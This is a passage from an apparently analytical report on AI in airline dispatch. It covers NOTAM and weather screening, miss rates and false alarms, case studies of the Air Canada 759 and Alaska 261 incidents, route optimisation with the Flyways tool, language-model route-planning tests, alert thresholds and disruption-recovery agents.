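The evidence on weather is thinner. Darrell and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 94 invented scenarios at Half Moon Bay. Each model read a METAR and a transcript of pilots' radio calls, then labelled the situation normal or dangerous. Most versions achieved an average F1 above 0.85 across the two labels, even with small open models. Stronger models have since been released. The study was about post-flight safety reviews, and many of the hazards were in the radio calls, such as two aircraft approaching the same runway. About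 two-thirds of the scenarios were dangerous, a far higher share than a dispatcher would see on an ordinary day. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would miss bad weather or raise false alarms before a release.

Most weather screening needs only fixed rules. Language models are more useful for free text, such as pilots' reports of ice or turbulence. For NOTAMs, an airline can run rules and a model side by side and move a notice to the top if either flags it. If the rules missed 5% of critical notices and the model 2%, the pair would miss 0.1%, provided their errors were unrelated. The pair would actually miss more, because both are likely to miss a badly worded notice.

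### Why the miss rate matters more than accuracy

Suppose an airline operates 1,500 flights a day and each flight has two critical notices, meaning notices that could endanger the flight if nobody acted on them. A tool that missed 0.5% of these 3,000 notices would miss 15 a day, or nearly 5,500 a year.

Overall accuracy can hide this. At 100 notices per flight, the airline handles 150,000 a day, of which 147,000 are not critical.

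| Tool | Critical notices missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 3,000 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Misses 0.5% of critical notices and wrongly flags 10% of the rest | 15 | 14,700 | 90.2% |

The first tool is more accurate but useless. The second would show the dispatcher about 12 notices per flight, two of them critical, which is a reasonable number to read. False alarms still matter, because a tool that flags 60 notices per flight hardly helps. But missing a closure may be much more serious than a false alarm, which wastes only a few seconds.

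The same conflict shows up in one of the experiments. Liu and colleagues had an expert mark useful details, such as a mention of snow, that fell outside the standard fields in 500 notices. They then used GPT-4.1 Nano in a chain of steps to find those details. The first version found 96% of them, and 84% of what it returned was correct. Adding a stage in which the model checked its own proposals raised the share that was correct to 92% and F1 from 89% to 92%, but misses rose from 4 in 100 to 7. The researchers built the chain to improve their dataset, not for live use, where the version with the lower F1 might well be safer because it misses fewer details.

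An average miss rate also doesn't show whether the misses share a cause. Fifteen misses could be 15 unrelated problems on 15 flights, or one runway closure that the tool misread for every flight to the same airport that morning. A tool that reads each notice once and reuses the result is prone to the second pattern, so airlines should count both the flights affected and the separate notices missed. Even if the tool misses nothing, airlines need to test it on hundreds of known critical notices to show that its miss rate is below 0.5%.

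Ranking notices instead of deleting them gives the dispatcher and captain a chance to catch some of the 15. If they spotted nine in ten, a figure invented for illustration, one or two a day would get through. Ranking also keeps the full list on file, so the airline can later find the notices that the tool placed too low and measure its miss rate, even if nobody read to the end of the list.

*ITA Airways adopts AI for more agile dispatch workflows* (Pergola, 2026) describes a tool, developed with the airline, that summarises NOTAMs and sorts them by importance, with categories such as closures and runway conditions. Dispatchers use it to compare several airports quickly, then still read the notices for their chosen airport in depth. If the tool misses a closure there, the dispatcher has a good chance of finding it. The airline loses an option if the tool wrongly marks another airport as closed,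 but the flight is no less safe.

Pergola, a dispatcher and instructor at the airline, reports that colleagues ran the old and new systems in parallel and understood situations faster with the new one. The account appears in a trade magazine article about the supplier's product and gives no miss rate.

### A notice that nobody acted on

Shortly before midnight on July 7, 2017, Air Canada flight 759 from Toronto approached San Francisco with 140 people on board. A controller had cleared the Airbus A320 to land on runway 28R, but the crew lined up with a parallel taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. Nobody was hurt, but the pilots abandoned the landing so late that the A320 descended to about 60 feet and cleared the second airliner by 10 to 20 feet.

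The airport had closed the other parallel runway, 28L, at 23:00 for construction, and its lights were off. The crew expected to see two lit runways and land on the right-hand one. They mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R.

A NOTAM about the closure was in the flight release. According to the NTSB, it appeared on page 8 of 27, with the words for "runway" and "closed" in bold and a red label marking it as new. The first officer could not recall reading it. The captain had seen it and said they discussed it at the gate but gave it little weight because the captain expected to land before the closure. But they were scheduled to land three minutes after the runway closed, and they took off 49 minutes late. The NTSB found no evidence that they reconsidered the notice after the delay. At 23:21 the crew received an airport information message that also included the closure, in the middle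 of 14 lines of capital letters. Neither pilot remembered seeing it.

The NTSB concluded that the crew did not review the notices effectively, so they were unaware of the closure and mistook the taxiway for the runway. It listed fatigue, an untuned landing aid and Air Canada's poor presentation of the notice among the contributing factors. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours.

Even a crude filter would have found this notice, and the airline's system had already highlighted it, so it would count as a success on a test of extraction. The failure was in getting the information to the crew when they needed it. The NTSB suggested that the notice was easier to forget because readers tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. A fixed rule that lists destination closures first would avoid that.

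In this case, a program that rechecked notices against the arrival time after the late takeoff would have shown that the flight was now due almost an hour after the runway closed. It could then have prompted the dispatcher to send a short message saying that 28L would be dark and only one runway lit. Nobody can know whether that would have been enough for a tired crew that had already overlooked the closure twice. An airline evaluating its screening should therefore also count how often crews and dispatchers acted on the critical notices that its tool flagged.

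### Changes to the official sources

After the San Francisco incident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA bring together human factors experts to improve how airlines present such information to pilots. The FAA is now replacing its NOTAM system, but that project began with concerns about reliability. In January 2023 a failure in the old system halted departures nationwide for about 90 minutes. The FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS)* describes a cloud-based replacement, supplied by CGI Federal, that exchanges data in near-real time.

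MeriTalk's *FAA Claims Victory in First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul* (2026) reported that the FAA moved thousands of users to the new service in mid-April 2026, shut down one of its two old systems and planned to retire the other later in the year. *NOTAM System Changeover Expected April 18* (Ryan, 2026) reported that notices would keep their existing format for the time being. As of May, the FAA had still not released details of any improvements to formatting or filtering, according to AVweb's *FAA Completes First Phase Of NOTAM System Overhaul*. A steadier feed helps screening tools, but airlines still have to sort the notices themselves.

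A tool also needs to detect when its feed has failed. If notices stop arriving, the screen looks the same as on a quiet day, so the software should show when it last received data and warn the dispatcher if the gap gets too long. Communications can also fail outside the NOTAM system. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) attributes that November's nationwide halt, which lasted about four hours, to a telecommunications outage affecting air traffic control centres.

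Weather sources may change too. The FAA's *Flexibility Enhancements of Weather Reporting Systems* (2026), a rule proposed in May, would replace references to National Weather Service reports with references to reports prepared by the FAA and other sources it approves. The FAA explained that the weather service no longer provides reports in the way the rules describe. Public comments closed on June 22. Under the proposal, screening software would have to record where each report came from and check that the source was approved. If two approved sources covered the same airport, the software could also alert the dispatcher when their reports differed.

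## Planning routes, fuel and alternates

Once the dispatcher knows which runways are open and what weather to expect, they plan the flight's route, cruising altitude and fuel load. Airlines have long used software to calculate these. Newer AI tools mostly change the inputs to the calculation, by predicting storms and traffic, and errors in those predictions are harder to catch than errors in arithmetic.

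### A search for the cheapest path

Airliners mostly fly between named positions called waypoints, along connections called airways. Planning programs search a network of about 400,000 waypoints, with 900,000 connections at each of 43 altitudes, according to *An Eikonal Approach for Globally Optimal Free Flight Trajectories* (2026). They give each connection a cost and look for the route with the lowest total.

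*Error Bounds for Discrete-Continuous Shortest Path Problems* (2022) explains that programs usually solve this kind of problem with A\*, a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm starts at the departure airport and repeatedly extends the cheapest partial route found so far. Once it finds the cheapest route to a waypoint, it keeps that route and discards any others to the same waypoint. A\* adds an estimate of the remaining cost, so it spends little time on waypoints in the wrong direction.

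Because of wind, the shortest route is often not the fastest. An aircraft with an airspeed of 450 knots needs 150 minutes to fly 1,000 nautical miles into a 50-knot headwind. A route that is 50 miles longer but avoids the wind takes 140 minutes.

Airlines also pay for time, so the program minimises a combined cost:

*cost = fuel burned + cost index × flight time + charges for crossing other countries' airspace.*

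The cost index expresses what a minute is worth to the airline, here in pounds of fuel. Suppose a minute is worth 60 pounds. With time converted to fuel, a route that burns 15,000 pounds in 150 minutes totals 24,000 pounds, while one that burns 15,250 pounds in 145 minutes totals 23,950. The program picks the faster route although it burns more fuel. At 40 pounds a minute, it would pick the slower one. The airline sets the index. *Stochastic Flight Plan Optimization* (Romani de Oliveira, Altus and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by Boeing researchers, notes that the index can reflect crew hours, the need for the aircraft elsewhere and passengers' patience.

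The route must also comply with traffic flow restrictions. Air traffic authorities maintain about 20,000 of these and update them daily, and controllers reject routes that break them, according to *Logic-Constrained Shortest Paths for Flight Planning* (Euler, Maristany de las Casas and Borndörfer, 2024). In the paper's example, a flight that enters Germany from Switzerland on its way to southern England must leave the European mainland via Bruges.

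With such a rule, a simple search can miss the cheapest legal route. Suppose two partial routes from Croatia meet over Germany, one through Switzerland and one through Austria. If the Swiss one is cheaper so far, Dijkstra's algorithm discards the Austrian one. But only the Swiss one has to go via Bruges, and that detour may make it more expensive overall. Euler and colleagues first find the cheapest route while ignoring the restrictions, then check it. If the route breaks a restriction, their program splits the problem in two, requiring a particular connection in one branch and forbidding it in the other, and searches again until it has the cheapest legal route.

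Many commercial systems save time by choosing the path across the map at a guessed altitude, then working out the climb, cruise and descent, adjusting the fuel and repeating. The result obeys the limits but may not be the cheapest possible. Faster computers allow fuller comparisons. Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (2026) describes a planning system from the supplier Skywise that computes several complete plans at once and colour-codes whether each is valid. The cargo airline reports fuel savings of up to 10% a month, but this is a best case based on one month's comparison, and the airline announced it jointly with the supplier.

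### A worked example of the legal minimum

The domestic rule in eCFR's *Fuel supply* requires a flight to carry fuel for an alternate only if it needs one. Under eCFR's *Alternate airport for destination*, that depends on the forecast from one hour before to one hour after arrival, so the forecast affects how much fuel a route tool must plan for.

For example, a flight to Dallas/Fort Worth burns 6,000 pounds of fuel an hour, and its possible alternate is Austin, 40 minutes further on. The Dallas forecast gives a ceiling of 4,000 feet and 6 miles' visibility until noon, then a ceiling of 1,800 feet, below the 2,000-foot limit. A route tool proposes a path five minutes quicker than the usual one.

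| | Usual route | Suggested route |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 150 minutes | 145 minutes |
| Expected arrival | 11:03 | 10:58 |
| Period the forecast must cover | 10:03 to 12:03 | 9:58 to 11:58 |
| Alternate required | Yes | No |
| Fuel to Dallas | 15,000 pounds | 14,500 pounds |
| Fuel to Austin | 4,000 pounds | None |
| 45-minute reserve | 4,500 pounds | 4,500 pounds |
| Legal minimum | 23,500 pounds | 19,000 pounds |

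The quicker route burns 500 pounds less fuel. It also removes the legal requirement to carry 4,000 pounds of alternate fuel, although the weather at Dallas is the same and the two arrivals are only five minutes apart. A dispatcher would probably carry that fuel anyway to allow for likely delays. A program that aimed for the legal minimum would leave it out, because the added weight makes the aircraft burn more. Airlines should therefore report savings from shorter flying separately from savings from carrying less fuel.

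Rules for longer flights leave more room for error. According to the eCFR, a scheduled jet flying outside the 48 contiguous states must normally carry enough extra fuel to fly for another 10% of the flight time, then reach its alternate, then hold for 30 minutes at 1,500 feet. On a ten-hour flight, the 10% alone is an hour's fuel.

### Three kinds of software

Companies describe very different programs as AI flight planning. An airline has to test each kind in its own way.

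| Software | What it produces | Typical error | How to find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | The cheapest route for given inputs | A good answer to wrong inputs | Recalculate, and check the inputs |
| Machine-learned forecast | Expected storms, traffic and delays | A confident prediction that turns out wrong | Compare many predictions with what happened |
| Language model | A route or an instruction, from a written request | A route that breaks a stated limit | Test the route against the limits |

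These tools can also be combined. A forecast can supply the optimiser's inputs, and a language model can turn a dispatcher's request to stay well south of the storms into a limit on the optimiser's routes. If the language model gets the request wrong, the optimiser still produces a legal route, and the dispatcher can notice the mismatch on a map more easily than a subtle error in the route itself.

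### Language models as route planners

The most direct test had language models plan the routes themselves. In *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent*, Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave four models a map of the Dallas–Fort Worth area with two, four or seven no-fly zones and asked for a list of waypoints. The routes were for small electric aircraft that take off vertically, not airliners. Geometry software counted a route as valid if it joined the right two points, stayed inside the permitted area and crossed no no-fly zone.

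The researchers tested each model alone and then with two aids. One was a memory that supplied two earlier successful plans. The other was a reviewer that combined the geometric check with a second model, which judged from a picture of the route whether it met the operator's wishes.

| Planner | Invalid routes, model alone | Invalid routes, with memory and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.4% | 6.2% |
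| o4-mini | 15.6% | 9.3% |
| o3-mini | 20.4% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7% | 44.4% |
| A\* | 0% | Not applicable |

The memory helped partly because it contained plans for the same map, start and finish. Airlines fly the same city pairs every day, but storms and closures move, so the memory might help less in real dispatch. The task also left out most of what makes dispatch difficult, including real weather, other traffic and limits on energy, and its no-fly zones were invented and stationary. AI companies have since released stronger models, which would probably make fewer errors.

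The language models' one advantage was that they could adjust a route when asked to stay clear of hazards, fly a short distance or use few waypoints, whereas A\* only minimised distance. Even when the models worked alone, their routes passed 3.9 to 5.0 kilometres from the nearest hazard on average, against 1.9 for A\*, and were at most a few percent longer. But a programmer could also add a safety margin around each hazard and run A\* again, so the comparison mostly shows that ordinary language is a convenient way to state a preference.

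Two other tests point to the same division of labour. *PilotBench* (2026) asked 41 language models to predict an aircraft's next position and attitude from its recent track. One small model kept to the required format but gave valid values only 0.7% of the time, so correct formatting is little evidence that an answer makes sense. The study suggests letting language models interpret intentions while specialised software enforces the physics. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) set models 300 multiple-choice questions on aviation rules and ground operations and found them persistently less reliable than experts. Neither study tested airline route planning.

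An invalid route is only a nuisance if a separate program rejects it and the optimiser supplies another. At an airline with 1,500 flights a day, a 6.2% error rate would mean 93 rejections a day. The dangerous errors are those the program cannot detect.

### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Flyways, the route tool that Alaska Airlines adopted in 2021, mainly combines forecasting with a search for better routes. Its founders had worked on self-driving cars, predicting how other vehicles would move. Kwon, a science journalist writing for *Aerospace America*, reports that Alaska invited them to its operations centre in 2018. They found dispatchers using decades-old software and paper weather charts, and one Alaska manager described a dispatcher flipping between 19 browser tabs. The team spent about two years developing the software with the dispatchers before the trial.

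Alaska Airlines dispatchers had usually chosen from a few prepared routes. For Seattle to Boston, they might use one when the wind was from the west and another when it was from the south. Kahn (2021), in *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*, describes how the Flyways software estimates where other aircraft will be, where congestion will build up and how storms will develop, then looks for a custom route that does better than the prepared one. Some of the modules that make these estimates learn from historical data, and others learn by trial and error in simulation.

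According to Time, a red box lights up on the dispatcher's screen during ordinary planning when Flyways has a suggestion. It might be a small change of path that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. The dispatcher accepts or dismisses it, and on a dismissal the software prompts for a reason, such as weather or nearby airspace. The developers use the answers to improve later suggestions, but filter some out so that the program doesn't just copy the dispatchers' habits. Dispatchers used to settle a route about two hours before takeoff, but Flyways can propose changes several times within those two hours.

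The software also shows the airline's flights together. Before, two dispatchers sitting opposite each other could plan flights that reached Boston at the same time, and controllers would have to hold one of them.

In the six-month trial, which began in May 2020, Flyways found a possible saving on 64% of flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions. A dispatcher uneasy about the weather might refuse a route towards a storm that the program predicted would clear in time. Dispatchers also refused some routes that differed from the FAA's preferred ones, because they knew the agency might reject them.

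Alaska reported saving an average of 5.3 minutes per flight and 480,000 gallons of fuel in total. Time wrote that the trial covered every continental flight, while Kahn wrote that it covered a small fraction of the normal schedule. The pandemic had cut the schedule, which may explain some of the difference. Time gives a large jet's fuel burn as 600 to 750 gallons an hour. At that rate, 480,000 gallons is about 640 to 800 hours of flying, or 5.3 minutes on each of some 7,000 to 9,000 flights. That is far too few flights for six months of an airline's whole continental schedule, so the average probably covers only the flights that took a suggestion, perhaps one in five if each flight received at most one suggestion.

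Later figures are similarly modest. For January to September 2022, the airline calculated that it saved 2.7 minutes per flight and 6,866 metric tons of carbon dioxide, or about 716,000 gallons of fuel at the trial's ratio of emissions to fuel. That is consistent with the current estimate of roughly a million gallons a year, which is about 0.13% of the 750 million gallons Alaska burned annually before the pandemic. The airline also told Rose that Flyways saves tens of thousands of hours in the air, but flying even 10,000 fewer hours would save at least 6 million gallons at Time's burn rate. The claimed hours are therefore inconsistent with the fuel estimate unless the airline counts hours in some other way.

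Dispatchers were sceptical at first, but Bret Peyton, who runs the operations centre, said they came round fairly quickly once they saw results. The airline told the dispatchers' union from the start that it did not intend to cut jobs. Brad Ward, a dispatcher of 21 years who worked with the developers, told Time that the program was smarter than its user. That is a good sign for adoption but less reassuring for safety, because a dispatcher who thinks so may be slower to refuse a bad route.

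Delta and United now use Flyways too. Air Space Intelligence's *ASI Selected by FAA to Modernize the National Airspace System* (2026) claims the platform supports a substantial share of US domestic air travel. Neither airline appears to have published an acceptance rate or a measured saving.

### What an acceptance rate measures

An acceptance rate measures how often dispatchers agreed with the tool, but not whether they were right to agree. Suppose Flyways makes 1,000 suggestions, 20 of which depend on a dangerously wrong storm prediction, and dispatchers accept 320. The acceptance rate is 32% whether they recognise and reject all 20 bad suggestions or choose no better than chance, in which case about six of the bad routes are flown.

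A change in the acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. Alaska expected its dispatchers to accept more suggestions as they got used to the software. A rise could mean that the predictions had improved, that dispatchers had learned when to trust them, or that dispatchers had stopped checking. Unlike airline statistics, experiments that deliberately give people wrong route advice can separate these explanations.

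To judge safety, an airline would need to compare flights where dispatchers accepted the tool's suggestions with flights where they refused them, looking at diversions, late reroutes around weather, encounters with severe turbulence, and fuel on landing relative to the plan. If dispatchers accept suggestions mostly on calm days, the accepted routes will have a good record whatever the quality of the tool. Comparing flights on the same route in similar forecast weather would help correct for this. The airline can also check dispatchers' reasons for refusing against what happened, for example whether a storm that worried them cleared as predicted.

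Nobody outside the companies appears to have published a measurement of Flyways' effects on fuel or safety. Jayant Mukhopadhaya, a researcher at the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, told Kwon that Alaska's numbers were in line with expectations and that the reduction was not huge. That is an informed opinion on plausibility rather than a check of the data. Measuring the saving independently would also take care, because it is the difference between the route flown and an alternative whose flight time has to be estimated.

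### Legal plans built on bad forecasts

A rule-checker is a separate program that tests a finished plan against the limits, whether an optimiser, a language model or a person drew it up. It can confirm that every airway is open, the fuel adds up, the forecast ceiling passes the alternate test and the destination's forecast weather is above landing minimums on arrival. Because the limits are written down, a checker can in principle catch every violation of them.

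The rules, however, mostly refer to forecasts. In the Dallas example, the suggested route is legal with 19,000 pounds of fuel and no alternate, because the forecast keeps the ceiling above 2,000 feet until noon. Suppose the low cloud and storms arrive at 10:50 instead. The aircraft reaches Dallas at 10:58 with 4,500 pounds, cannot land, and turns for Austin at once. It gets there with 500 pounds, enough for five minutes' flying. The checker correctly passed the plan because it broke no rule, and even a checker that engineers had proved correct would have done the same.

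Old airspace data causes the same trouble. When a government website showing restricted airspace once went offline, Flyways planned around the areas that were usually closed at those times, which Time counts in the program's favour. That was a sensible stopgap, but a checker using the same assumptions would approve a route through an area that the military had closed only for that day. The tool should mark such a route as relying on assumed closures, so that the dispatcher can phone someone to confirm them.

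Errors in forecast wind are usually less dangerous than errors in forecasting storms, where a small mistake in timing or position can mean the airport is closed when the aircraft arrives. If an aircraft covers 1,000 nautical miles with a 20-knot tailwind instead of the forecast 50, it arrives about eight minutes late and burns some 800 pounds more fuel, well within the reserve. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues observe that legal reserves are much larger than typical prediction errors. Some rules also include an explicit margin. When a twin-engine jet will fly far from any suitable airport, an airline using an approved wind forecast must make the forecast wind 5% less favourable when calculating diversion fuel.

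Most commercial systems treat a single forecast as certain. One remedy is to plan for several at once. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues used 21 forecasts from a US weather model, 20 of them with slightly varied starting conditions. They found a route for each forecast, tested every route against the 20 varied forecasts, and chose the one with the lowest average cost. They then compared 699 long-haul plans with ordinary optimisation, using weather reconstructed afterwards from observations. Their method burned less fuel in 55.8% of cases, the same in 43.8% and more in 0.4%. The average saving was only 33 kilograms.

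For safety, the spread between forecasts matters more than the average. The same system can show the dispatcher the route with the smallest worst-case fuel burn, which may differ from the cheapest one. Counting forecasts could also help with alternates. If 4 of 21 forecasts put Dallas below its limits, the dispatcher has a reason to carry fuel for Austin even though the official forecast doesn't require it. The experiment did not cover severe weather. It used forecasts in six-hour steps with grid cells about 60 nautical miles wide, which is too coarse to place a thunderstorm over one airport.

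Airlines can also limit a machine-learned forecast to adding fuel or an alternate when it predicts worse weather at the destination than the official forecast does. Otherwise, they would plan from the official forecast. The airline loses some savings under this rule, but a wrong prediction can then only make the flight carry too much fuel. The rule doesn't cover routes through areas where the program expects a storm to clear, so plans for those routes should include enough fuel to fly around the storm.

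### The FAA's contract with the same company

In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth about $875 million to build software for managing air traffic across the country. One part will replace the agency's existing traffic flow system, according to AVweb's *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software*. The other, called SMART, will use airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict congestion before aircraft depart. The FAA says SMART could identify delays days, weeks or months ahead, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI-Enabled ATC Software*. *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) reported in September that a limited rollout had begun in the Washington area, with full use expected by 2028.

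Dispatchers would benefit most from better estimates of traffic delays, which they now have to judge for themselves. If the FAA expected a 20-minute queue into Dallas and told airlines before departure, the dispatcher could load another 2,000 pounds of fuel or agree on a later takeoff. Earlier warnings would also let airlines move flights in the schedule and leave fewer reroutes to the last two hours. It is uncertain whether SMART can do this nationally, and critics quoted in NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) argue that it won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

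The contract also weakens one check on route tools. Peng Wei, an engineering professor at George Washington University, told Kwon that AI route planning probably attracts less regulatory scrutiny partly because the FAA reviews the routes. If the airline's tool and the FAA's system share data or prediction methods, they may misjudge the same storm in the same way, and the FAA's acceptance of a route would be weaker evidence that the forecast was sound. Airlines that use Flyways could compare its forecasts with another supplier's and ask the FAA which parts of the two systems are the same.

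## Watching flights and handling disruptions

A flight plan relies on forecasts, so flight following largely means comparing the plan with what is happening. Each aircraft reports its position, altitude, speed and remaining fuel by data link, and the dispatcher checks them against the plan. The dispatcher also monitors weather radar, new forecasts, other pilots' reports of ice or turbulence, new NOTAMs and air traffic restrictions. Maintenance control tells the dispatcher about new defects and, according to the FAA's advisory document on operational control, helps the dispatcher and captain decide whether to continue or divert.

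Most of this information calls for no action. When something does, the response depends mainly on whether the dispatch release still fits the flight. The airline must amend the release whenever the flight cannot go ahead on its original terms, and the dispatcher and captain must both agree to the change. On the flight from San Diego to Dallas, with Austin as its alternate, the responses might look like this:

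| What changes | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Another crew reports turbulence ahead | Message to the captain |
| A headwind uses some of the spare fuel | Message, then closer watching |
| The forecast for Austin drops below its minimums | Amended release with a new alternate |
| Dallas closes for longer than the aircraft can hold | Diversion |
| The crew reports a malfunction | Conversation between the captain, dispatcher and maintenance control |

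### Setting an alert

An airline that uses alerting software has to choose how far a flight may drift from its plan before the dispatcher's screen lights up. For fuel, a useful quantity is the amount that the aircraft could burn while waiting and still reach its alternate with the reserve intact:

*spare fuel = fuel on board − expected burn to the destination − fuel to the alternate − 45-minute reserve.*

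Suppose the San Diego flight leaves with 25,500 pounds of fuel, 2,000 more than its legal minimum. After 75 minutes, halfway to Dallas, it should have 18,000 pounds left. If it burns 5% more than planned all the way, it will arrive with 1,250 pounds to spare. At 10% more, it will have only 500 to spare, enough for five minutes of holding.

The airline can calculate the threshold from the time a response takes. If a dispatcher needs six minutes to notice an alert and look at the options, and up to four more to reach the captain, an aircraft holding over Dallas may burn 1,000 pounds before the two can agree on a plan. A threshold of 1,000 pounds would flag the flight that is burning 10% too much but not the one burning 5% too much. Because a single fuel reading can be wrong, the software might wait for two low readings in a row. If the aircraft reports every five minutes, it burns another 500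 pounds in a hold during that wait, so the threshold has to rise to cover it.

Some limits, such as the weather minimums at an alternate, come from the rules. There is no written limit for an odd track or an unusual speed. For these, an airline can score its past flights by how far each departed from the normal pattern, then pick the cutoff that catches most of the flights that ended in trouble without flagging too many others. Few flights end in trouble, so the airline has little data to test the cutoff on.

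### Thirty false alarms for three real problems

Take an airline with 1,500 flights a day, three of which develop a real problem. Its software detects 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 2% of the other flights. On an average day it produces

- 3 × 90% = 2.7 true alarms;
- 1,497 × 2% = about 30 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 12 is real. At 38 flights to a desk, the airline has about 40 desks, so each desk gets less than one alarm a shift. A dispatcher would see a real alarm about once in 15 shifts.

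The strict and loose settings below are invented to show what moving the threshold does.

| Setting | Real problems detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real problems missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 97% | 6% | 90 | 33 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 30 | 110 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | 3 | 329 |

The strict setting misses three times as many problems as the middle one, though it looks best to dispatchers because two in five of its alarms are real. A false alarm takes only a minute to check, so the loose setting's 90 alarms across 40 desks would be manageable if this were the only alert. But ten kinds of alert at the middle setting would produce 300 false alarms a day, or between seven and eight per desk. Dispatchers who have learned that most alarms are false may also respond more slowly to a real one.

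Airlines should also ask suppliers whether a false-alarm rate is per check or per flight. Software that checks a flight every five minutes for two and a half hours makes 30 checks. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the software would wrongly flag 45% of flights, or about 680 a day. To keep the rate at 2% per flight, it could raise a false alarm only about once in 1,500 checks.

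The share of alarms that are real also changes with the weather. If storms gave 60 flights a real problem, the same software would produce 54 true alarms and 29 false ones, so nearly two in three would be real. But the 83 alarms would arrive within a few hours, mostly at the desks responsible for the stormy region. An airline that tuned its alerts on average days could overload those desks when the alerts were most useful.

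### Emergencies

An emergency takes a dispatcher's attention away from their other flights, and the FAA warns in its advisory document that the added workload could lead to errors or omissions that endanger those flights. The agency tells airlines to have procedures for isolating the emergency, moving the other flights to another qualified dispatcher, and bringing in more help.

Handing flights to colleagues also takes time. A dispatcher who has 20 active flights and keeps one needs 19 minutes to hand over the rest, at one minute's briefing each. That is about as long as the aircraft in the Dallas example can hold. Software could shorten this considerably by listing the flights in order of urgency, with the fuel, alternate and open problems of each, and by showing which qualified colleagues can take more flights. A dispatcher could then hand over the three flights that need a decision in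 the next half-hour and leave the rest for later. A colleague can check the list against the flight records. This only works if a colleague is free, which depends on how the airline staffs for bad days.

Advice on the emergency itself is much harder to automate because there are few past cases and the most important facts may come up only in conversation with the crew. Both difficulties arose on Alaska Airlines Flight 261.

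On January 31, 2000, the MD-83 left Puerto Vallarta for San Francisco and Seattle. During the climb, the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that keeps the nose level, jammed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) traces the jam to worn threads on the screw mechanism that moves the stabilizer, which the airline had not lubricated enough. For about 45 minutes the aircraft was too heavy to land normally, and no checklist called for landing as soon as possible, so the board found the crew's decision to fly on understandable. Flight recorder data suggest the crew began talking to company maintenance staff at 15:21, about an hour and a half after the stabilizer last moved.

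Neither the crew nor maintenance could find the cause. The captain discussed the fault and the weather with maintenance and dispatch, and decided to divert to Los Angeles. San Francisco had a direct crosswind, and an aircraft with a jammed stabilizer has to land faster than usual. At 15:52 someone in dispatch warned that the flight would probably have to wait an hour to an hour and a half in Los Angeles before leaving again, because air traffic control was limiting the flow of aircraft. The captain replied that this was not a reason to call, and raised a concern about flying past suitable airports.

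The NTSB concluded that dispatch staff appeared to have tried to steer the crew towards San Francisco, and that the captain's choice of Los Angeles was prudent. At 16:09, just after talking with maintenance staff in Los Angeles, the captain ran the stabilizer's motor again. The jam broke and the aircraft dived. The crew recovered, but about ten minutes later the mechanism failed completely. All 88 people on board died.

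The NTSB did not list dispatch among the causes, and it could not determine how much the attempts to free the stabilizer had contributed. It recommended that pilots with a flight-control fault do only what the checklist says and then land at the nearest suitable airport. It also wanted FAA inspectors to check that dispatchers and maintenance controllers received training and instructions to help them support such a crew. The recommendation against suggesting continued flight for the sake of the schedule came from this accident.

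Alerting software would probably have helped little. The aircraft was flying about 18 knots faster than planned, which might have set off an alert, but on a screen it would have looked as if the crew was making up time. The crew reported the fault by radio. A program that ranked diversion airports by delay could have done harm, because it would have favoured San Francisco for the same reason dispatch did. Airlines that show schedule costs on a diversion screen should therefore remove them as soon as a crew reports a fault that may threaten the flight.

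### Repairing the schedule

Schedule costs do belong in the work that follows a disruption, when aircraft, crews and passengers are in the wrong places. Suppose a diversion makes an aircraft three hours late for its next departure from Dallas. Another aircraft is already there, scheduled to leave two hours after the first was due out. If the two swap flights, the first flight leaves on time and the second leaves an hour late, which cuts the total delay from three hours to one.

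Swapping two aircraft works only if both have enough seats, neither misses planned maintenance, and the crews are qualified and within their duty limits. With ten aircraft and ten flights, there are more than 3.6 million possible assignments. A person under pressure looks at a handful of them, while a program can search them for the plan with the lowest total cost of delays and cancellations.

Software companies now sell agents for this work, meaning programs that gather information and carry out several steps towards a goal. Ryan (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, reported that the flight-software company announced three of them in October 2026:

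- Trip Trading helps crew members exchange trips.
- Target Mastery helps planners build crew schedules.
- Augmented Ops Control compares the options when something disrupts the plans for an aircraft or its crew.

According to the company, the system considers cost, fatigue, crew connections and the reserve crews available. It explains its recommendations, and people decide whether to act on them. The company was looking for airlines to join a development phase and expected a wider release early in 2027, so there are no results yet from routine use.

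The amount of human control may vary by airline. In July, when Jeppesen ForeFlight launched Airflow, the platform these agents run on, it told customers they could keep as much or as little human control over key decisions as their operations required. Little human control may be reasonable for trip trades, since a program can check the rules on rest and qualifications and there are usually days to notice a mistake. On a disrupted day, the same setting would let software change which aircraft flies a route minutes before departure.

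Each aircraft swap requires a new flight plan and release, because the replacement aircraft burns fuel at a different rate and has its own defects. If a recovery plan contains 100 swaps and a new release takes ten minutes, the plan creates 1,000 minutes of dispatch work. Split evenly among forty desks, that is 25 minutes each. If the ten desks nearest the storm had to handle all the swaps, each would need 100 minutes, and the flights would miss the departure times in the plan. A recovery tool should therefore treat dispatchers' time as a limit, as it does crew hours.

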